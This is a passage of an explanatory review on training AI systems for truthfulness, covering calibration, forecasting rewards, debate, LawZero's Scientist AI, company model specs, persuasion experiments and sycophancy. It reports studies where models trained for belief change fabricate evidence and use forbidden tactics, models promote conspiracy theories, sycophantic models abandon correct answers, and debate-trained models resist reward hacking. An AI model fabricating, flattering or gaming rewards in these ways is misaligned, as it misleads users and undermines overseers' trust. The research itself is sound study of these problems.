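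Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had the model attach a confidence to every claim so that it could leave out the doubtful ones. They found that rewarding accuracy and calibration together led the model to give all its claims high confidence, so they trained the two in separate stages. On biographies, 65.9% of the resulting claims were correct, compared with 47.1% for a rival method. But on a broader test, a true claim had a higher confidence than a false one only about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On biographies, the gap between confidence and accuracy was also larger than in the original model (0.189 against 0.124).

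### Training on forecasts

A forecast can be checked once the event happens. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that collects questions about future events and has a model search for evidence and state a probability. When the outcome is known, the system rewards the model with the negative of its Brier score. The researchers trained a model this way for eight consecutive days.

Most training uses events that have already happened, because waiting for new outcomes is slow. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions drawn from news. Training on the Brier score alone did little to encourage attempts at hard questions, because a low-confidence answer scores almost the same whether it is right or wrong. Adding a point for a correct answer worked better, and the model then answered "Unknown" only about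 4% of the time. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scoring rules on 965 new questions. Training with any of them improved the original model's Brier score and calibration. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, while a logarithmic score produced the best calibration.

These results may partly reflect memory. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that a model's training text may already include the outcome. A model that has memorized who won an election will appear to forecast it well, and training will reward it for confidence that it can't justify on new questions. The survey also describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated, but treats this as suggestive evidence that good rewards can partly make up for size.

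### Debate between models

Some questions have no answer key or future outcome to check an answer against, and may be too hard for the person judging the answer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge, with training rewarding the system that wins. Honesty becomes the winning strategy only if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

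*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives this assumption mixed support. Models were most persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, but they sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for the opposite side. A judge impressed by polish could therefore reward the wrong debater.

The results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports experiments that recorded judges' opinions before each debate, to distinguish what they learned during it from what they already knew. People's judgements became more accurate after debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a problem for developers because training requires far more judgements than people can supply.

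*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate, with an AI as the judge, were less likely to learn to win the judge's approval without doing the task well. The paper leaves tasks that no program can check to future work, although debate would be most valuable for them. Debate also offers little protection against an error that both debaters share, since neither has a reason to point it out.

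### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Most of these methods correct a model that has already learned to imitate what people write. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to change that earlier stage of training. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines the plan of LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded.

LawZero would first rewrite the training text to attribute claims to their sources. "The Earth is flat" might become "a forum user wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. The model would treat the truth of the claim itself as unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence. If someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth posts, the model would learn more about the people who write them, but would not necessarily assign the claim a higher probability. Users would phrase their questions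 in "fact mode", the wording that the training data reserves for established information.

This should make the model less likely to repeat a claim just because it is common. But someone still has to decide which statements count as established, which would reopen the disputes about truth standards. If nearly every source shares a mistake, attribution alone won't reveal it.

The proposed system has a generator that suggests explanations and lines of reasoning, some of which may be misleading, and an estimator that assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so LawZero wants to train it without any feedback about the effects of its predictions. If an estimator warns that a bank will fail, for example, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. An estimator rewarded for being right could learn to make such self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero plans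 to address this by asking during training how likely an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that about eight months of mathematical work had identified conditions under which the chance of the system doing harm of its own accord is vanishingly small. Bengio had not yet published the proofs, and said a forthcoming paper would cover the version that only makes predictions. Such a proof holds only if training meets its conditions, and it does not cover people misusing the system.

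The first application would be a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio has since extended the design to agents, systems that act towards a goal. An agent would choose between possible actions using the estimator's probability that each will achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal. Bengio believes the same mathematics can give agents similar guarantees. Goodhart's law is a concern because the agent would select actions for their high estimates.

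Bengio suggested that the design might also be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that the companies had not seen the mathematics and were too absorbed in competing to change their methods. Other critics argue that the approach would be less sound in practice than in theory, or would arrive too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio answers that the approach can reuse most existing data and techniques and be built in stages.

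### What companies tell their assistants about truth

Companies also write down how an assistant should treat the truth. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents they use to shape their models' behaviour. xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts, which are instructions the model receives before a conversation begins.

Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, concentrates on honesty and rules out even white lies, as well as true statements chosen to create a false impression. Anthropic also asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and reasoning, even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. This guards against repeating received opinion, but it relies on Claude judging correctly when the official body is wrong.

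The chapter "Seek the truth together" in OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on the user's own reasoning. The assistant should take an objective point of view by default and help people reach their own conclusions without steering them. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, point out that the document ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. Penalties of 0.1 and 9 for a wrong answer both fit that ranking, but under the first a model should answer when it is about 10% sure, and under the second it should wait until it is 90% sure.

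Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has described Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. In its July 2025 prompts, xAI instructed Grok to consult sources representing all sides, to assume that viewpoints in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. These instructions guard against deference to the press, but assuming that media viewpoints are biased before evaluating them is also a bias.

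None of these texts guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to flatter users when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed newly added instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and to "keep it engaging", which it said had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values. Later that month, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI then instructed the model to rely on its own analysis.

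Assistants from all three companies have also been overconfident on factual questions. Kalai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro the SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rules in each prompt. When the rules were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. All four models date from 2025, and Anthropic published its constitution after releasing Claude Opus 4.5, so the test does not show how well newer models follow these documents.

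## When an assistant is rewarded for persuading

Persuading people means bringing their beliefs closer to a position that someone chose in advance. When that position is true, persuasion also informs people by bringing their beliefs closer to the facts, but an assistant rewarded for persuading gets the same reward when the position is false.

Suppose a user gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and an assistant persuades them to raise it to 70%. If the assistant is rewarded for the change in belief, its reward is 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. The user's squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09 if the claim is true, but rises from 0.16 to 0.49 if it is false.

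Arguing only for the more likely side would not solve this. If the evidence supports a probability of 60%, the user's average error under the Brier formula is 0.28 at a belief of 40%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.36 at 95%. An assistant that pushes the user from 40% to 95% leaves them less accurate than before the conversation, but earns more reward than if it had stopped at 60%.

El and Zou found that training models to win over a simulated audience made their sales pitches more misleading. A much larger project measured both persuasion and accuracy in conversations with real people.

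### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group.

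GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages, and a version of it with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated closely with the software's (0.84), though all 198 came from one model.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect, and training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. The instructions given to the model had a larger effect. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction.

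Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the assistant wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model.

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate:

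| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to supply facts also lowered accuracy. With it, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But among models that had received the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

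Hackenburg and colleagues then examined the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. The AI made an average of 22.1 claims in these conversations, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A participant in one of the 500 conversations therefore heard roughly seven false claims instead of one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

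### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues think the messages persuade by packing in more claims. Across the eight kinds of instruction, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. But the instructions also changed the length and style of the messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the claims from that of everything else.

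Falsehoods could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a by-product of it. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all the experimental conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The evidence therefore leans towards falsehoods being a by-product, perhaps because a model told to produce 25 facts runs out of accurate ones.

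A follow-up study supports this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, by 4.6 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

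The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of conversations, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants also seemed unable to tell when the AI was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the AI had lied or made things up.

If accurate and inaccurate claims persuade equally well, a persuader has no need to lie while it still has true things to say, but it also loses no persuasiveness by making inaccurate claims once it runs out. The effects fade over time, and five to ten months later the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

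### A prosecutor rewarded for belief change

Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies is a mild form of optimisation. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning, which can change a model's behaviour much more. They used records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which they could check to identify invented facts.

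A small language model from the Qwen family acts as the prosecutor and sees all the evidence. A larger one acts as the juror and sees only the background to the case and what the prosecutor presents. After each of three rounds, the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f

where μ₀ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and r_f is a score for setting out the answer in the required format. The researchers instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward does not depend on honesty or on whether the defendant committed the crime.

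A neutral juror began with a belief in guilt of 0.5, while a stubborn one began at 0.1 and was told to discount weak arguments. After the prosecutors had trained for 100 steps, the stubborn juror's average shift toward guilt rose from 0.49 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor, and from 0.37 to 0.86 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The largest possible shift was 0.90. Across 100 test cases with evidence of varying strength, the trained prosecutors left this juror about 96% sure of guilt on average.

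Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six against the stubborn juror. Nearly every game contained at least one, compared with 73% for a prosecutor trained against the neutral juror. In a theft case, a trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although every trial in the collection took place before 1914. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what probability to assign.

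The habit carried over to two settings the models had not been trained on. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. Both models made up substantially more claims than before training, and the larger one made up more than twice as many.

### Deception and hallucination

A model acting as prosecutor might knowingly invent a witness, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or might invent one and mistake it for part of the record, which they call hallucination. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked each version of the model whether the claims were true. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, while the model was still acting as prosecutor.

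The models recognised some of the claims as false and accepted others. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognise, but the later models were worse at recognising any given fabrication. All the models made more mistakes when playing the prosecutor than when not. Training therefore seems to have made the fabrications cruder and weakened the model's ability to notice them. The test is indirect, since a model that can identify a falsehood when asked may not have done so while writing it.

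### Which remedies worked

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. They also trained some versions on 614 clean conversations before reinforcement learning began. Both measures helped, but their effect faded as training for belief change went on. Some models used forbidden tactics even after identifying them as forbidden in their reasoning.

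A penalty in the reward lasted better:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × r_f − 0.3 × (number of forbidden tactics used)

After 200 steps with the list of tactics in the prompt, the results were:

| Training | Forbidden tactics per game, 4B and 8B models | Belief shift, 4B and 8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −56.7% and −55.3% | +27.3% and +26.0% |
| Penalty after clean conversations written by GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% and −60.5% | +31.0% and +48.5% |

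The second combination gave the best balance, comparable to that of the much more capable GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But the prosecutors gained far less persuasiveness with the penalty than without it. Without the penalty, the belief shift had risen by roughly 76% and 132%. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of fact.

The design of the penalty may be part of the reason. It counts each tactic once per game, so the first fabricated claim lowers the reward by 0.3 and the next five don't lower it further. The penalty is also too small to deter lying when the evidence is weak, which is when the defendant is most likely to be innocent. Suppose honest argument can raise a juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.7, and fabrication can raise it to 0.9. Honesty earns a reward of 0.6 and fabrication earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the prosecutor does better by being honest. If the evidence is poor and honest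 argument reaches only 0.5, honesty earns 0.4 and fabrication still earns 0.5, so the prosecutor does better by lying.

The models learned to detect fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Rewarding fabrication will produce it even in a model that can recognise it.

### How far the result extends

Wei and colleagues' juror is a language model instructed that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true, whereas a real juror can doubt that a witness exists. This may explain why fabrication was among the tactics most strongly associated with belief change in their study, while false claims were not especially persuasive to Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds, and that models gave more weight to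 signs of credibility. A prosecutor trained on human jurors might learn different tactics.

The prosecutors were also small models, though one with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The same model played the juror and identified the forbidden tactics, so a prosecutor might have learned to hide them from it. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they checked only 30 conversations.

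Even so, researchers are already building similar rewards. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards a persuader after every turn for the change in a simulated listener's beliefs.

### Persuading people out of false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that accurate dialogue can persuade. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by 20% on average and had barely recovered two months later, according to Carnegie Mellon University. MIT Sloan notes that the conversations had less effect, but still some, when the theory was central to a participant's worldview.

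Later experiments extended the result. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the method on 1,224 Americans who endorsed such theories. In another experiment with nearly 1,000 people, described in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked whether participants thought they were talking to a person or an AI, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than their source.

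These experiments tested AI only on the side of the truth, so they could not show whether truth gave it an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both sides. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for it or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

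| Version of GPT-4o | Belief change when arguing for | Belief change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. But in the first experiment, debunking changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, compared with 7% for promotion. And when the researchers followed a promotional conversation with a correction, belief fell below its original level.

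The instruction to be accurate cut the promotional effect by about two-thirds and barely weakened debunking. In 14.8% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's. The model could still mislead people with selected true facts, as in the cold remedy example.

The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time and gave them permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among people assigned to hear the case for them. The other three complied:

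| Model | Belief change when arguing for | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |

The most persuasive of the three models produced the fewest false statements, which again suggests that false statements aren't what makes the models persuasive. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing only three can't settle the question.

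People were more careful about what they would pass on. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by less than 9 points with every model after a promotional one. The posts were mock-ups that nobody published.

### Whether people learn whom to trust

Users might learn from experience to ignore an assistant that misleads them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using puzzles about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each participant discussed five questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition.

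When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Arguing for the truth helped an adviser only when participants had been confident in their initial answer. A company therefore cannot rely on users to punish a misleading assistant on subjects where they never find out the answer, such as most political and many medical questions.

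### Persuasion that nobody requested

An assistant can also change minds without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users with everyday questions about politics, marketing, mental health and how things work. All but three of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions.

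These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the audit's list of persuasive techniques includes logical appeals, encouragement and citing evidence. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 68.9% of replies, and explaining why antibiotics don't cure a cold would count as one. The users were simulated, and the audit did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or whether the replies were accurate. The results do suggest that designers can't make an assistant neutral by banning persuasive techniques, because almost any useful explanation contains one.

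### What to reward instead

Persuasion conflicts with truth when the assistant's position is fixed before it looks at the evidence and the listener can't check what it says. The conflict is mildest when the position is true and well supported, because the assistant has plenty of accurate points to make. It grows as the honest case gets weaker, because making things up then increases the reward more.

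Where the answer is known, a designer can reward the improvement in the user's belief accuracy instead of movement towards a chosen position:

reward = (b − o)² − (a − o)²

Here b and a are the user's confidence in a claim before and after the conversation, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Moving a user from 40% to 70% now adds 0.27 to the assistant's reward if the claim is true and subtracts 0.33 if it is false. If the evidence supports 60%, the assistant does best on average by bringing the user to 60%. The formula also penalises misleading users with true facts, because the reward depends on the belief they end up with.

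However, an assistant could earn this reward by inventing evidence for a true conclusion, so the designer also needs a penalty for false claims. The penalty should apply to every false claim and, on average, exceed what the claim could add to the reward. If the checker catches only half of false claims and a lie can add 0.4 to the reward, the penalty has to be more than 0.8. The same penalty suits sales and negotiation, where the business wants the assistant to win people over.

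Many political questions have no known answer to put in the formula. For these questions, a designer should not reward an assistant for changing users' opinions in either direction, but could still reward it if users afterwards know the relevant facts better and can describe each side's case correctly.

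## Whether users and companies will accept a more truthful system

A system rewarded for accuracy still needs users and a company to pay for it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. After talking with an assistant, though, people tend to rate it higher if it agreed with them.

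### What people like after one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it near 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where readers had voted that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

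Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds, either with a model that endorsed their conduct or with one that disapproved of it. People who got the endorsement rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Across the experiments, people rated answers that agreed with them 9 to 15% higher in quality.

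The experiments had no neutral model, so they can't show whether people were drawn to agreement or put off by disapproval. Participants often described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the same mistake in other experiments, where people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. So people may want an accurate assistant and still choose a flattering one, because they already think they are right and mistake agreement for accuracy.

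Hall and Hart (2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with users, one that challenged them, and a popular chatbot in its ordinary form. Each of the 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their choice that mattered to them with one of the three. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean essay on the experiment, people enjoyed the agreeing chatbot more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one. Lee gives no effect sizes and notes that feeling one has learned something is different from making a better decision.

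Naveed and Fain tested how much agreeableness it takes to win approval. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be very agreeable, and gave a fourth no instructions. They first asked each version about common misconceptions and repeatedly pushed back in favour of a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

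| Version | Correct after pushback | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| No instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Very agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the objective version lowest. But they liked the very agreeable version, which gave up nearly all its correct answers, no more than the one without instructions. A company that made this model more sycophantic would therefore have made it much less accurate without increasing approval. The participants discussed opinions and never saw the misconception test, so they were not knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant.

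### When the right answer is known

Users have little chance to catch an error when the subject is an opinion or a quarrel. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested factual claims instead. The 98 participants rated 40 claims true or false, could ask for advice, and could then change their answer. After each claim, they learned whether they had judged it correctly. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each. On average, participants were right 56% of the time before advice and 72% after it.

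A step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this style or a plain statement of the key evidence helped most. Participants preferred a different style, which surrounded the key fact with side details, and found it quick and uncomplicated. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, for example, participants read that Daniel Rutherford called the gas "noxious air" that year, and why. This style raised accuracy by about 10 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

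Even with immediate feedback, therefore, the most useful style was not the most popular. Participants' preferences were still partly reasonable, because they also disliked advice that answered with questions, which took longer without significantly improving accuracy. The comparison between styles is weak because each style had its own five claims, and some claims may have been easier to correct than others. Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so any advice that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores.

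Jones and colleagues found that feedback affected behaviour more strongly. People who saw the correct answers largely stopped following an adviser that was always wrong. Users can apparently learn which assistant to rely on even if they don't come to like its manner.

### Whether liking predicts staying

A company cares more about whether users come back than about how they rate one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some used no AI, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful throughout, and those who used it felt increasingly understood. Yet dropout did not differ significantly between the three versions. Naveed and Fain's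 participants also did not talk less to the objective assistant, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion compared with 3.38 for the version without instructions.

These results are the closest evidence on whether a truthful assistant would keep its users, but they address the question only indirectly. Both studies paid participants, and Ibrahim and colleagues added a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions. The challenging version also argued with people about personal decisions, which is different from being accurate. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on people's use of AI over time, notes that controlled trials typically last only weeks. A user might take months to discover that an assistant's encouragement was worthless, or to get tired of being corrected.

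When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45.4% chose a neutral or challenging assistant, which is a large market.

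Public complaints show the same division. In online discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users said ChatGPT's constant agreement made its feedback meaningless, while others valued the affirmation and compared it to therapy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too sycophantic, and in August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Users reacted strongly, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI then gave GPT-4o back to paying users and made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to *OpenAI softens GPT-5 after backlash, restores GPT-4o and accelerates shift to GPT-6*, from the news aggregator Particle News. Users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, so the episode is stronger evidence that an unwelcome manner can hurt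 a product commercially than that accuracy can.

### Changing the tone and keeping the content

If people object mainly to how an assistant disagrees, a designer could soften the wording and leave the facts alone. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tried this with a chatbot that gave the same dietary advice in different styles. The direct version told users not to eat a burger, fries and a coke, while the polite one asked whether they had considered fruit and vegetables. People were less resistant to the polite advice, but they also found it unengaging.

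In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people read a verdict on an imagined quarrel, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth had no significant effect on how right people felt, how highly they rated the answer or whether they wanted to return. People preferred replies that took their side in both styles.

Acknowledging how someone feels may work better than general friendliness. In experiments described by PsyPost, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly for the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. This suggests that a designer can keep much of the enjoyment while removing much of the harm. If someone is furious that a sister missed a birthday dinner, an assistant could say that the disappointment is understandable and then ask whether the sister knew the date had changed.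 Developers who train a model to respond this way have to retest its accuracy, because training models to be warmer has raised their error rates.

### How companies are paid

A company's income also affects which errors it can tolerate. Suppose a company can release either an agreeable assistant or a truthful one. Users have 100 conversations a month with the first and 90 with the second. The first completes 70% of tasks correctly and the second 80%.

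If the company shows advertisements and earns 2 cents per conversation, the agreeable assistant brings in $2.00 per user each month and the truthful one $1.80. Mistakes cost the company nothing unless they drive people away. Advertising can also influence the answers. If the company earns a commission when a user buys something, it has a reason to train the assistant to persuade.

A subscriber pays $20 a month whether they have 10 conversations or 100, and every extra conversation adds to the company's computing bill. Revenue from each subscriber therefore depends on how long they stay. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If 6% cancel, the average falls to about 17 months and $333. The company gains from accuracy if errors make people cancel, but it gains from flattering users if they cancel because the system corrects them.

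Suppose instead that a business pays $1 for each task done correctly, and each failure costs the AI company $2 to fix. The agreeable assistant earns the company 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $2 = $0.10 per task, and the truthful one earns it 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $2 = $0.40. This arrangement rewards accuracy most directly, but it penalizes only the errors the customer finds. A customer will notice a program that crashes but may miss a false statement on page 40 of a market report.

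### What the companies say they optimise

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT by whether people do what they came to do, not by time spent or clicks. It said it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Cheng and colleagues' results cast doubt on this sign, because people said they were more likely to return to the model that had distorted their judgement. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and that the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

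In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest plans. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT says. In February, Anthropic said Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that funding an assistant through advertising would create an incentive to treat a question about poor sleep as a chance to sell something. Google had been putting ads in its AI search summaries since 2024. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and ads they see.

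OpenAI's promise addresses the risk that an advertiser might buy a favourable answer. It does less about the incentive to make conversations pleasant so that people have more of them, which exists even if advertisers never see the training data. An outsider could check for advertisers' influence by comparing answers with and without advertisements, but checking whether the model is built to encourage more conversations requires knowing which measures the company uses to choose between versions of it.

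### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed meets this requirement, as does one that shows everyone the most popular posts.

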